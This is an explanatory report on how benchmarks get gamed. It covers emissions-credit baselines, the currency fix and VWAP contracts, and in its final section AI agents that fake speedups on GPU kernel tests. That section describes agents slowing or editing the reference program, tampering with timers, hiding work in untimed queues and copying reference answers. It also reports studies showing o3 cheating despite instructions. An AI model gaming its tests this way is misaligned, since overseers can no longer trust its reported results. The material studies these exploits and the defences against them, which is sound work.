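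CDM Watch wanted a waste ceiling of 0.2%. The panel's draft offered the Board a choice of 1% or 1.4%, and replaced the highest historical output with the average, as CDM Watch (2011) describes. The Board also considered allowing 1.2% for factories that burned the waste from production lines that could not earn credits. The sixth version of the methodology settled on 1%. The effect on a factory making 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, at $10 a credit and a production cost of $1.7 million, would be:

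| Waste ceiling | Creditable HFC-23 | Credits | Value | Value as a share of production cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 30 tonnes | 351,000 | $3.51m | 206% |
| 1% | 10 tonnes | 117,000 | $1.17m | 69% |
| 0.2% | 2 tonnes | 23,400 | $0.23m | 14% |

A 1% waste ceiling is below the lowest rate in the monitoring data, so a factory like those in the data would gain nothing by raising its waste rate. It would still gain by making more HCFC-22, though less than under a higher waste ceiling, because each extra tonne earns credits until the factory reaches its output ceiling.

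Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that lower ceilings missed the underlying problem. In Calel's model, a factory owner first decides whether to produce, and the regulator then decides whether to grant credits. Once the factory is running, refusing credits means the gas goes into the air, so the regulator grants them. The owner expects this and produces, whatever the regulator has threatened. In practice, regulators were tougher than the model predicts. The CDM excluded new factories, and the European Union eventually refused the credits altogether.

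From 2013, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred companies in the EU's emissions trading system from using HFC-23 credits. IEMA's *EU Regulation 550/2011 published 8 June* reports that the main concern was that high returns from burning HFC-23 encouraged factories to keep making HCFC-22. New Zealand introduced a similar ban.

A ban on the credits removes the incentive to produce extra waste gas, but also the incentive to burn it. Munnings and colleagues warned that factories leaving the CDM could vent gas equivalent to about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. They saw direct funding for the burning equipment as one option, and Calel also favoured direct funding if the CDM could not commit to withholding credits. If the funding covered only the cost of burning, a factory would have little to gain from producing more waste, but the funder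 would get no credits in return.

### Baselines under the Paris Agreement

The UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, the baseline standard for the Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism, took effect on 16 May 2025. It allows three kinds of baseline. One uses the emissions of the best available technology that is economically feasible. Another uses the average emissions of the best performers among comparable activities, at most the top 20%. A factory would find it hard to raise either of these baselines by producing more waste itself. The third uses the project's own actual or historical emissions, but only where data on similar activities are limited.

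For this third kind, the standard requires lowering the baseline by at least 10% of the gap between it and the project's expected emissions, or by more if the estimate is very uncertain. The reduction must then grow each year by at least 1% of the first year's baseline emissions. Suppose a factory would normally emit 100 units and a project cuts this to zero. With a 10% cut, its first-year baseline would be 90, or 135 if the factory had inflated its past emissions to 150. The inflation would gain it 45 units of credit, compared with 50 without the cut, so the cut hardly weakens the incentive to inflate.

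A second check could do more, because it requires the project to compare its baseline each year with a cautious estimate of business as usual and use the lower figure. This would catch the inflation if the estimate came from other factories. But the standard also allows projects to estimate business as usual from their own emissions before the project, adjusted for any trend towards better performance. If those emissions were inflated, both figures could be too high.

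The standard does require each methodology that uses a site's history to address how many years it covers and how much they vary, which should make a single inflated year less useful. It also requires conditions that exclude projects where perverse incentives could arise. Much of the protection still depends on whoever writes each methodology and on the UN body that approves it. The best-technology baseline sets emissions per unit of output, so a factory could still earn more by producing more.

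A draft second version from 2026, also titled *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, would extend the standard to programmes that group many projects together and keep the same five-step procedure for setting a baseline.

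## Currency dealers and brokers graded against prices that include their own trades

The chemical factories had to produce extra waste gas to raise their baselines, but a currency dealer can shift its benchmark just by carrying out a client's order, because the benchmark is a market price that includes the dealer's own trades.

Suppose a pension fund asks a dealer to buy €500 million for it. Exchange rates change from second to second, and the fund can't easily see what others were paying at the time, but it can compare the dealer's price with a published benchmark rate. Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, notes that investors use currency benchmarks both to value their portfolios and to judge how well a dealer has executed their orders. A fund that values its holdings at the benchmark rate has a further reason to trade at it, since any other price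 shows up in its accounts as a gain or a loss.

### The 4 p.m. fix and the volume-weighted average price

The best-known currency benchmark is the WM/Reuters 4 p.m. London rate, which traders call "the fix". Its publisher samples trades from a short window around 4 p.m. and uses them to calculate one rate for each currency pair. Until 2015 the window lasted one minute. In *Benchmark Manipulation*, Verstein (2015) says the leading benchmark takes into account only about 2% of the currency market.

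The volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, counts each trade in proportion to its size. If p is the price and v the volume in each period, then

VWAP = sum of (p × v) ÷ sum of v

If 100 units trade at 10.00 and 300 units at 10.20, the VWAP is 10.15. The period can be a whole day or much less. For the main US crude oil future, the exchange uses the two minutes before 2:30 p.m. New York time.

A broker trades on the client's behalf and passes on whatever price it gets, so the VWAP serves only to grade it. The broker can easily do well on this grade, which measures cost as the gap between the price it pays and the VWAP. A broker that does 10% of the trading at every moment of the day pays exactly the VWAP, however the price moves. One that handles most of the day's volume has a measured cost close to zero even if it trades badly, like the fuel buyer in the first section whose own purchases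 had a large weight in the benchmark. The grade also leaves out the effect of the order on everyone's price. If the client's buying keeps the price at 101 all day instead of 100, the broker pays 101, the VWAP is 101, and the measured cost is zero.

A dealer, by contrast, often buys for its own account and then sells to the client at the reference price, so that price determines the dealer's profit.

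### How a dealer's buying raises the fix

Suppose the dealer promises to sell the pension fund €500 million at the fix. It buys the euros at an average of $1.3005 and the fix turns out to be $1.3010. The fund pays $650.5 million for euros that cost the dealer $650.25 million, so the dealer gains

500 million × (1.3010 − 1.3005) = $250,000

The dealer may have been skilful or lucky, or it may have moved the fix. Suppose the euro starts at $1.3000, nothing else affects it, and every €100 million the dealer buys raises the price permanently by $0.0002. After the dealer buys all €500 million, the price is $1.3010 and the dealer's average cost is $1.3005. If it finishes just before the window opens, the fix is $1.3010, and the whole $250,000 comes from its own buying. An order twice as large would earn four times as much, because both the price rise and the quantity double.

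If the dealer instead buys at a steady pace during the window, and the fix is the average price over the window, its average cost is still $1.3005. The fix is also $1.3005, so the dealer gains nothing. If it buys half beforehand and half during the window, the fix is $1.30075 and the dealer gains $125,000. The dealer buys the same amount at the same average cost in each case, so its profit depends only on how much the fund pays.

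The dealer needs €500 million to keep its promise, so buying that much is necessary hedging, even though it moves the price. Buying early is harder to classify. It could be a sensible way to spread out a large order, and it exposes the dealer to a loss if the euro falls before 4 p.m. But it also raises the price the client will pay.

Buying more than the order requires is easier to judge, because the extra purchase hedges nothing. If the dealer buys another €100 million just before the window, at an average of $1.3011, the fix rises to $1.3012. The dealer can sell the extra euros afterwards at the same average price. Before trading costs, it breaks even on them and earns another $100,000 from the fund.

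Someone who buys an asset to raise its price usually has trouble profiting, because selling pushes the price back down. Verstein points out that selling at a benchmark price avoids this problem. The dealer already has a buyer for its €500 million, at a price that depends on a small part of the market.

### Fines in 2014 and a longer window

In November 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion for failings in their currency trading. The FCA had investigated the 4 p.m. fix and the European Central Bank's 1:15 p.m. fix. It found that traders at different banks had formed tight-knit groups and shared information about their clients' orders, using code names for the clients. The traders used this information to plan their own trading, then tried to manipulate fix rates and trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to limit a loss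 by trading once a price reaches a set level.

The FCA's *Final Notice RBS*, its formal decision against the Royal Bank of Scotland, records that some managers responsible for the trading desks knew about this kind of behaviour or at times took part in it. Clients had complained in October 2010 and January 2012, and in November 2011 a trader had questioned whether sharing client information was appropriate. According to the FCA's notice to UBS, whistleblowers there had been reporting misconduct by currency traders since November 2010.

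Shared information makes early buying safer. A dealer that buys before the window risks a loss if other banks are selling. If it knows that those banks also have large orders to buy, it can be more confident the price will rise. *Banging the Close*, a working paper on fix orders, models this exchange of information as a game between traders and finds that seemingly innocent sharing can support very stable collusion.

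The regulator did not object to hedging itself. A case summary by the law firm RWK Goodman (2014) explains that a bank may trade to manage the risk of a client's order, and may profit or lose by doing so, but may not try to move the rate so that the client pays more than the bank did. Whether the dealer's $250,000 was legitimate therefore depends on why it bought when it did.

In 2015 WM/Reuters lengthened the window from one minute to five. Baldauf, Frei and Mollner think the main motive was concern about dealers manipulating the fix at their clients' expense (*Principal Trading Arrangements*, 2020). A burst of buying that lifts the price for 30 seconds fills half of a one-minute window but only a tenth of a five-minute one. The longer window is less effective against a dealer that buys before the window opens if the price stays high, as in the example above.

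*From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Evans of currency trading around the 4 p.m. fix as academic evidence that traders manipulated benchmarks. But according to *Banging the Close*, heavy trading at the fix can also be the best way for a dealer to carry out a fix order. A jump in the price at 4 p.m. would therefore not be enough to show that dealers had colluded.

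### Why clients accept a price the dealer can influence

The fund could ask the dealer for a fixed price when it places the order. The dealer couldn't manipulate that price, but it would lose money if the euro rose before it had finished buying. Baldauf and colleagues point out that a dealer may be less willing than its client to bear this risk, or may have to hold capital against it, and will charge for it. The $250,000 in the example is about 0.04% of the fund's bill, and the fund could reasonably prefer to pay that if the dealer would charge more for a fixed price.

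If the client wants the dealer to avoid this risk, it still has to choose which market price to use. In Baldauf and colleagues' model, the client can see the market's prices and volumes but not the dealer's own trades. Suppose the dealer must buy 20 units over two periods, and other traders account for 100 units of volume in each. The price in each period is 100 plus 0.1 for every unit the dealer buys in that period. Unlike in the earlier example, the effect on the price disappears when the period ends. The table shows the dealer's gain per unit if the client pays the final price or the VWAP:

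| Dealer's purchases in periods 1 and 2 | Dealer's average cost | Final price | Gain at the final price | VWAP | Gain at the VWAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 10 | 101.00 | 101.00 | 0 | 101.00 | 0 |
| 5 and 15 | 101.25 | 101.50 | 0.25 | 101.02 | −0.23 |
| 0 and 20 | 102.00 | 102.00 | 0 | 101.09 | −0.91 |

A dealer that receives the final price does best by buying 5 units in the first period and 15 in the second. The client then pays 101.50 instead of 101.00. The dealer keeps 0.25 of the extra 0.50 and loses the rest by trading inefficiently. A dealer that receives the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) does best by splitting its purchases evenly. Moving five units to the second period shifts a quarter of its own purchases but only about 2% of the market's volume, so its costs rise much more than the VWAP does.

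Baldauf and colleagues prove that a contract at the final price is almost never best for the client. The VWAP contract is best under stronger assumptions, namely that the dealer affects prices only temporarily, can forecast volumes accurately, and sets its trading schedule in advance. If the first two assumptions are only roughly true, a contract based on the VWAP is still close to the best.

They regard the old one-minute fix as more or less a final price, and discuss a case that resembles the second row of the table. Cairn Energy, a British oil explorer, needed to change $3.5 billion into pounds and agreed to trade with HSBC at the fix. It alleged that HSBC had manipulated the fix by making a large volume of its own trades during the window. On an order that size, a 0.01% change in the fix is worth $350,000.

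Their analysis favours a still longer window and weights based on volume. But a longer window would make the fix a less up-to-date measure of the exchange rate, which matters to people who use it for other purposes. The case for the VWAP is also weaker if the dealer's effect on prices lasts. In the euro example, a dealer that buys everything at the start of the day raises both the price for the rest of the day and the VWAP. In a follow-up, *Block Trade Contracting*, Baldauf, Frei and Mollner (2024) allow for both temporary and permanent effects. The best weighted average then spreads most of its weight evenly over time but puts extra weight on the first and last prices. Because the first price comes before most of the buying, putting weight on it reduces what the dealer can gain by buying early.

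Larsson, Muhle-Karbe and Weber reach a more favorable conclusion about the fix in *Optimal Contracts for Delegated Order Execution* (2025). They find that the best contract of a simple linear form often gives the client almost as good a result as if there were no conflict of interest, and that this contract resembles a fixing contract for many reasonable parameter values. Whether clients should avoid the fix therefore depends a lot on how long a dealer's effect on the price lasts and which contracts are available.

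### Which trades should count most?

Baldauf and colleagues' dealer serves a single client. The traders in Duffie and Dworczak's model manipulate the benchmark when a distorted trade would gain them more on their other contracts than it costs. The administrator in that model decides how much weight to give trades of each size, aiming for a published price that is right on average and has the smallest possible mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value).

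If nobody manipulated the benchmark, the best weights would be equal, because in the model a small trade is as informative as a large one. But equal weights would let a trader move the benchmark cheaply with a tiny trade at a distorted price. The best weights therefore start near zero and rise with trade size. They level off for large trades, because otherwise the traders with the most to gain would make very large trades and dominate the average.

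This levelling off gives traders a reason to split large trades. If a trade of 10 units gets a weight of 6 and a trade of 5 units gets a weight of 4, a trader can split the larger trade in two and get a total weight of 8 at no extra cost. To remove the incentive, a trade twice as large must get at least twice the weight. Duffie and Dworczak show that, under a slightly stronger version of this requirement, the best weights are exactly proportional to size, which gives the VWAP. The VWAP is therefore the best linear unbiased choice when the administrator cannot detect or deter splitting. An administrator that can add up each trader's trades before weighting them, as LIBOR's did, can do better with weights that level off.

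In one of the paper's numerical examples, ten traders have an average trade size of half a unit and an average exposure of two units. With the best weights and no splitting of trades, about 28% of traders manipulate and the mean squared error is 0.142. With the VWAP, only about 7% manipulate, but the error rises to 0.19 because the VWAP gives too little weight to small honest trades and too much to manipulated ones, which are as large as possible. The least manipulated benchmark is therefore not always the most accurate. If the largest exposure is big enough relative to trading volume, no set of weights based on trade size can stop manipulation completely.

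These results depend on several assumptions:

- The benchmark is a weighted sum of prices, with weights that depend only on the size of each trade. This excludes the median and any rule that discards extreme prices.
- The cost of manipulating is proportional to the size of the trade and to the distortion in its price.
- Traders are equally likely to gain from a higher or a lower benchmark, and large exposures are rarer than small ones.
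- Traders do not collude, and the administrator cannot fine them.

The traders in the FCA's case shared information. Duffie and Dworczak's rule offers some protection against this, because the weight on one trade doesn't depend on the others, so traders in the model gain nothing by telling each other their exposures. But a manipulator in the main model distorts only the price of its own trade, while the euro dealer also raised the price for everyone who traded after it.

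### Means, medians and the cost of moving each price

Hernando-Veciana considers rules that Duffie and Dworczak leave out, and adds a fixed cost for each manipulated price, however small the change. The manipulator also faces a variable cost that grows with the size of the distortion. The aim is to find the benchmark that is most expensive to move by a given amount.

Suppose a benchmark is either the mean or the median of eleven prices, all at 100, and a manipulator wants to raise it to 101. If moving a price by d costs d², the cheapest way to raise the mean is to raise all eleven prices by 1, which costs 11. Raising the median requires raising only six prices by 1, which costs 6, so the mean is safer. If changing a price instead costs 1 however far it moves, the manipulator can raise the mean for 1 by raising a single price by 11, while raising the median still costs 6.

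So the mean is best when fixed costs are negligible and each further distortion costs more than the last. The median is best when variable costs are negligible. When both costs matter, the best choice can be a trimmed mean, which discards an equal share of the highest and lowest prices and averages the rest. If the honest prices are all the same, Hernando-Veciana's formula for the share to discard at each end is

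½ × (1 − marginal cost ÷ average cost)

with both costs measured for a price moved by twice the target amount, and the average cost including the fixed cost. This applies when fixed costs are large enough. With a variable cost of d², a fixed cost of 12 and a target of 1, the marginal cost is 4 and the average cost is 8, so the administrator should discard the top and bottom quarters.

Fixed costs matter most in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain make loans automatically. Changing a price there requires at least one transaction, which has its own cost. On a lending platform called Mango Markets, one trader spent $10 million inflating the price used to value collateral, then borrowed and withdrew more than $116 million and defaulted.

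For a currency dealer, the median's weakness probably matters more. The median protects well against a few extreme prices, but not against a dealer that buys steadily and so moves most of the prices in the window. Hernando-Veciana also suggests giving less weight to prices that are cheaper to distort, such as those in quiet periods. Unlike Duffie and Dworczak, Hernando-Veciana considers only how hard a benchmark is to manipulate, not how accurate it is when everyone trades honestly.

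### How many contracts can a market support?

Zhang examines how large the contracts tied to a benchmark can be before manipulation becomes a serious problem. The key measure is a trader's "capacity share". If a fall in the price would lead the whole market to buy another 100 units, and one trader would buy 10 of them, that trader's capacity share is 10%.

A trader's extra buying roughly equals its exposure to the benchmark multiplied by its capacity share. Suppose the euro dealer has a share of 10%. It needs €500 million for its client and gains from a higher fix on the same amount, so it buys about €50 million more than it otherwise would. Zhang defines manipulation as this extra trading, whatever the trader's reason for taking on the exposure. Under this definition, hedging can be separated from pushing the benchmark without reading the trader's emails, although capacity shares are difficult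 to estimate.

In Zhang's model, unlike Duffie and Dworczak's, traders always manipulate a little, but competition keeps the effect small. Using data on US futures markets, Zhang estimates that the largest trader's share of capacity ranges from about a tenth to a third. In the most competitive of these markets, contracts could be roughly ten times as large as the underlying trading before manipulation distorted prices much.

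Zhang also studied the auctions that set London's gold price. Even if bidders held contracts worth five to ten times the gold traded in the auction, manipulation would add variance equal to only about 4–15% of the normal variance in price changes between auctions. By contrast, in Zhang's model, manipulation adds about 22 times as much variance to the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, as true changes in volatility do.

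To help regulators find vulnerable markets, Zhang proposed a manipulation index that combines the volume of contracts, the volume of underlying trading and the largest capacity share. Under some assumptions, the square of the index is roughly the largest share of the benchmark's variance that manipulation could explain. The Chicago Booth business school reports that Zhang treats anything above 0.7, or about half of the variance, as a warning sign. A contract based on a natural gas index raised concern, while Brent crude, cattle and London gold raised little.

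Zhang assumes that all the trades behind a benchmark happen at one price, as in an auction, and says this may be reasonable for the currency fix. The model also assumes that each trader acts alone. Suppose two dealers each have a capacity share of 5% and a client order for €500 million. If they act separately, each buys about €25 million extra, or about €50 million in total. If they act as one, their combined share is 10% and their exposure is €1 billion, so they buy about €100 million extra. A regulator looking only at the largest single dealer's share would miss this increase.

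## AI agents that change the reference time in program speed tests

An AI agent in a program speed test can sometimes raise its reference time while spending almost nothing, because the reference is another program on the same computer. A currency dealer, by contrast, has to buy euros and risk losing money on them to push up its benchmark.

In a speed test, the agent receives a working program and has to write a faster one that produces the same results. The usual score is the speedup:

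speedup = reference program's time ÷ new program's time

If the reference program takes 100 milliseconds (ms) and the agent's program takes 90, the speedup is 100 ÷ 90, or 1.11. If the agent adds a 50 ms delay to the reference, the speedup becomes 150 ÷ 90, or 1.67, although the agent's program is no faster. Without the delay, the agent's program would have to run in 60 ms to reach 1.67.

The gas utilities' rewards depended on the difference between two prices, so adding a dollar to the reference price had the same effect at any price level. A speedup is a ratio, so the effect of a delay depends on how long the reference takes. Adding 50 ms multiplies the score by 6 if the reference takes 10 ms, by 1.5 if it takes 100 ms, and by only 1.005 if it takes 10 seconds. Many speed tests use kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processing units (GPUs) and can finish in a fraction of a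 millisecond, so even a tiny delay to the reference can greatly inflate the score.

### Three ways to fake a speedup

An agent can increase its measured speedup by slowing down or editing the reference, which raises the reference time. It can also tamper with the clock so that the recorded time for its own program is shorter than the actual time. Or it can copy the reference's answer. Most tests run the reference to get the correct output, and a program that can find this output can return it without computing anything, even though its recorded time is accurate.

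With a 100 ms reference and a new program that really takes 90 ms, the scores might look like this:

| What the agent does | Recorded reference time | Recorded new time | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing dishonest | 100 ms | 90 ms | 1.11 |
| Delays the reference by 50 ms | 150 ms | 90 ms | 1.67 |
| Makes the clock miss half of the new program's run | 100 ms | 45 ms | 2.22 |
| Copies the reference's answer in 1 ms | 100 ms | 1 ms | 100 |

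Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told AI agents to look for ways to cheat on KernelBench, a widely used suite of GPU programming tasks. One agent noticed that it could raise the speedup ratio either by making its own program faster or by making the reference program slower. It found the reference program in the computer's memory and made it do pointless calculations before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

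Agents that could read the scoring code used this trick successfully twice. Agents that couldn't read it never did in 49 attempts at the same task. Slowing the reference therefore seems less obvious than tampering with the clock, at least to an agent that has to guess how the test works. The researchers had asked the agents to cheat, so the results show that the trick is possible but not how often agents use it unprompted.

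### How often agents cheat on speed tests

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write GPU kernels and used the speedup as its reward. A GPU can work through several queues of jobs at once, but the KernelBench benchmark timed only the main queue. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 programs the model produced (33%) put work in other queues, where it was not timed. The overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold.

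Li and colleagues found that changing the instructions to the model was not enough, so they changed the timer to wait for every queue to finish. They also made the model's reward less sensitive to sudden jumps in the score, whether or not the jumps came from real speedups, and re-timed very large speedups on a second GPU. The final model had an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. This suggests that most of the original speedup of 18 was false, although it is not a clean before-and-after comparison because several parts of the training changed.

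The training also rewarded other shortcuts. Some programs reduced the size of the problem, while others stored earlier results and returned them when a new input had the same address in memory. Occasionally the stored result was close enough to the correct one to pass the accuracy check.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour in finished models. Its paper *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3. On HCAST, a broad collection of tasks that includes software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and Zhong and colleagues give METR's figure as 30.4%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

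METR suggests that the gap may be partly because o3 could read all of the scoring code on RE-Bench. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to connect the model to them. The counts include failed attempts, and METR thinks they may be much too low, because each of its two methods for finding suspicious runs missed cases that the other caught.

In one of METR's examples, o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel. Its program searched for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the step that makes the clock wait for the GPU, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time, so that plan is hard to attribute to a misunderstanding of the task.

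Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tried several such instructions on the Optimize LLM Foundry task, with 20 runs for each, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. A replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, found cheating in all ten runs of a task about speeding up training. Clearer instructions didn't help there either, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the count to three in ten. Ten runs is a small sample, though a fall from ten to three is unlikely to be chance. The replication also found signs of test awareness in o3, which might explain why describing the situation reduced cheating more than stating the rule clearly.

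*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The tasks covered data processing, searching through logs, rebuilding damaged datasets and speeding up programs. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Rates were highest overall on the program-speed tasks, where o3 used an exploit in 14.5% of runs, compared with 7.5% on data processing.

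Across all of Thaman's tasks, o3's cheating rate was 11.8%. Its rate is therefore 0.7%, 11.8% or 30.4% depending on the suite, and 100% on one task. The studies also counted different things, since METR reviewed suspicious runs by hand, while Thaman's software flagged actions such as reading the grader's files. A cheating rate depends as much on the test as on the model. None of the 13 models is among the newest, so Thaman's figures don't show how often current models cheat.

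Thaman also compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and the same first stage of training. After that stage, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reward and had an exploit rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples of good answers. This fits the idea that training by reward reinforces shortcuts, although the later training of the two models also differed in other ways.

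When Thaman made versions of the tasks that took more work to complete honestly but offered the same shortcuts, all 13 models cheated more often. The two Claude models' cheating rates rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but an increase in every model is unlikely to be a coincidence.

One example from Thaman resembles the 50 ms delay above. The agent had to make a matrix multiplication program run four times as fast. It edited the timing script to do fewer repetitions, added 50 ms to the reference time, and made only a superficial change to the program. The reported speedup was 5.1, of which 4.7 came from altering the test. If the two effects multiply, the program itself became only about 1.09 times as fast. Thaman describes the published traces as reconstructions of recurring patterns, so the example illustrates the behaviour but is not a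 measurement from a single run.

Agents also cheat on larger programs. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports a growing number of cases, including attacks on the scoring system, on GSO, a suite in which agents speed up real software.

### Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

In Thaman's standard set-up, the agent could read or change some of the files that the test relied on, which Thaman says is common in public test suites. When Thaman isolated the grader from the agent in a second set-up, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed about as many tasks as before (82.8% compared with 83.2%), so the isolation did not hinder honest work.

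The second set-up combined four measures, each of which was also tested alone. Running the grader outside the agent's workspace, with strict checks on answer format and protection for the test's own files, reduced the rate to 3.8%. Hiding files the agent didn't need reduced it to 4.1%, checking each step of the work to 4.4%, and randomising details such as file names to 5.2%. If each measure had removed the same proportion of exploits regardless of the others, the four together would have reduced the rate to about 1.3%. The actual rate was 0.8%, which suggests that when only one measure was in place, an agent blocked from one shortcut often found another.

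Isolation removes opportunities to exploit the test, so the 0.8% figure is weak evidence of how the same models would behave in a less protected one. Thaman also expects the benefit of isolation to shrink as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

Zhong and colleagues used AI agents to try to find the weak points in scoring code before anyone else did. One agent attacks the code, a second repairs it, and a check confirms that a legitimate solution still passes. The process repeats until the attacker fails or runs out of rounds. On KernelBench, this process cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to zero. The attack success rates of two stronger models that received no hints also fell to zero, from 76% and 61%.

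This measurement covered a single task, but KernelBench's simplest tasks all share the same scoring code, so the repairs should work on the others too. On Terminal Bench, where agents solve varied problems by typing commands, known exploits still worked 39% of the time, down from 50%. Repairs are probably harder there because the scoring code differs from task to task. The KernelBench repairs also blocked a legitimate way of loading custom GPU code. The check missed this because its one honest solution didn't use that method.

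### A time limit calculated from the hardware

Isolation protects the reference program from tampering. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, went further and based part of the score on a time that doesn't depend on any program. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 235 GPU tasks taken from 124 AI models. For each task, it calculates the shortest time in which the chip could finish. Engineers call this kind of limit the "speed of light", or SOL.

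A program has to perform a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain amount of data. The chip can do both at once, so the limit is the longer of two times:

- operations needed ÷ operations the chip can do per second
- data to move ÷ data the chip can move per second

One of the tasks involves about 126 megabytes of data. Moving it at the chip's 8 terabytes a second takes about 0.016 ms. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 ms, so that is the limit, and an agent can't change it by slowing down another program.

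The score also uses a baseline time, which NVIDIA sets for each release and keeps private. Call the new program's time T, the baseline B and the limit L. The score is

(B − L) ÷ [(T − L) + (B − L)]

A program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.0. Suppose the limit is 50 ms. The table shows the score with a baseline of 100 ms, and what would happen if someone managed to raise the baseline to 150 ms:

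| New program's time | Score with a baseline of 100 ms | Score with a baseline of 150 ms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 ms | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 ms | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 75 ms | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 50 ms | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A higher baseline still raises most programs' scores, so the baseline needs protection. But the gain shrinks as a program approaches the limit, and no baseline can raise a score above 1.0, whereas an ordinary speedup has no maximum.

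The limit also shows how much faster a program could still get. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a program's speedup over the reference and its distance from the limit. A program can run ten times as fast as a slow reference and still take more than ten times the minimum the hardware allows.

NVIDIA used its own team of AI agents to write fast programs for all 235 tasks, and the programs' median score was 0.732. A score of 0.5 meant matching the original reference program, written in PyTorch, a common software library for AI, and 0.732 meant closing about 63% of the gap between that program and the limit. NVIDIA then made the agents' faster programs the baseline for future entrants. A newcomer that matches them will score 0.5, so its score is not comparable with the agents' 0.732.

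The baseline is fixed only until the next update, when NVIDIA may replace it with something faster. In principle, a developer has a reason to hold back its best program if that program could become the next baseline, like the buyer in the first section whose costs this year would set its target for the next three years.

Huawei has a similar suite for its own AI chips. In *CANN Bench*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) score each program's speed on a scale from a baseline to a calculated hardware limit. They plan to update the baselines as Huawei's software improves, because an agent could otherwise get credit for beating an outdated one. Speed counts for half the total score by default, and the rest depends on whether the program compiles and gives correct results.

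### When the reference is fixed but the clock is not

Suppose the limit is 50 ms and the baseline is 100 ms, and the agent can change neither. A program that takes 100 ms should score 0.5. If the agent tampers with the clock so that it records 55 ms, the program scores 0.91.

The calculated limit catches the most obvious false times. If the clock had recorded 40 ms, the program would have appeared to run faster than the hardware allows, which Lin and colleagues treat as a signal to investigate. It isn't proof of cheating, because their calculation is based on the size of the data but not its contents, and an honest program can sometimes save time when many values repeat. The check also misses any false time just above the limit.

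NVIDIA's checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, while its agents were writing their programs. The most common problem, in 259 submissions, was arithmetic at a lower precision than the task required, which is faster but makes the comparison with the reference unfair. Another 134 interfered with the timing functions and 100 did work that the timer didn't measure, much as the CUDA-L1 programs had. A further 67 saved a correct answer during the accuracy check and returned it during the timed runs.

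About 40% of the flagged submissions therefore manipulated the timing. None of the reported types of exploit slowed the reference, which NVIDIA times separately. Most of the other flagged submissions did less work than the task required. A fixed reference protects against neither problem. The 14.5% figure includes only submissions that the checks caught, and a few of those may have been legitimate, since NVIDIA allows lower precision when the results stay accurate enough.

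NVIDIA's defences mostly target specific tricks. The test gives each program fresh inputs, clears stored data between runs, and checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. It also runs each submission in a separate process, and an AI judge reads the code. To stop programs from hiding work, NVIDIA bans them from using more than one queue, which also rules out legitimate programs that would benefit from doing so. It considers this acceptable because large kernels usually gain little from extra queues.

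A more general solution, which Zhong and colleagues mention as one possible repair, is to put the clock in a separate process that the submitted program can't alter. But an outside clock may also count the time needed to start the program and pass data to it. For a kernel that should take 0.06 ms, these overheads could easily exceed the kernel's own running time. They matter much less for a complete application that runs for seconds or minutes.

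### What a 1% error in the reference time does

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, tests agents on complete applications. Its 32 tasks are based mainly on scientific software, such as simulations of molecules and ocean currents. The agent has up to eight hours to work on a program and can try it on a public test. A separate private grader then rebuilds the program and runs it, usually on some inputs the agent has not seen.

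The grader times the original and the new program alternately on the same machine. This cancels out much of the difference between machines, but it relies on the new program being unable to interfere with the original's runs. The reward is the share of the original time that the agent saved:

reward = 1 − new time ÷ original time

A program scores zero if it is incorrect or no faster than the original. Cutting the run time from 100 ms to 90 ms scores 0.10. If the agent could add 50 ms to the original's time, the same 90 ms program would score 0.40.

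Liu and colleagues checked how sensitive the rewards were to a much smaller error. They took 625 correct programs from an earlier set of runs and recalculated the rewards as if every original program had taken 1% longer. Fifty of the 625 went from no reward to a positive one.

These had been at most about 1% slower than the original, so raising the reference time by 1% made them look slightly faster. Errors of this size are common. When the grader timed each of the 32 original programs against itself, the results ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, although the correct result is always 1.

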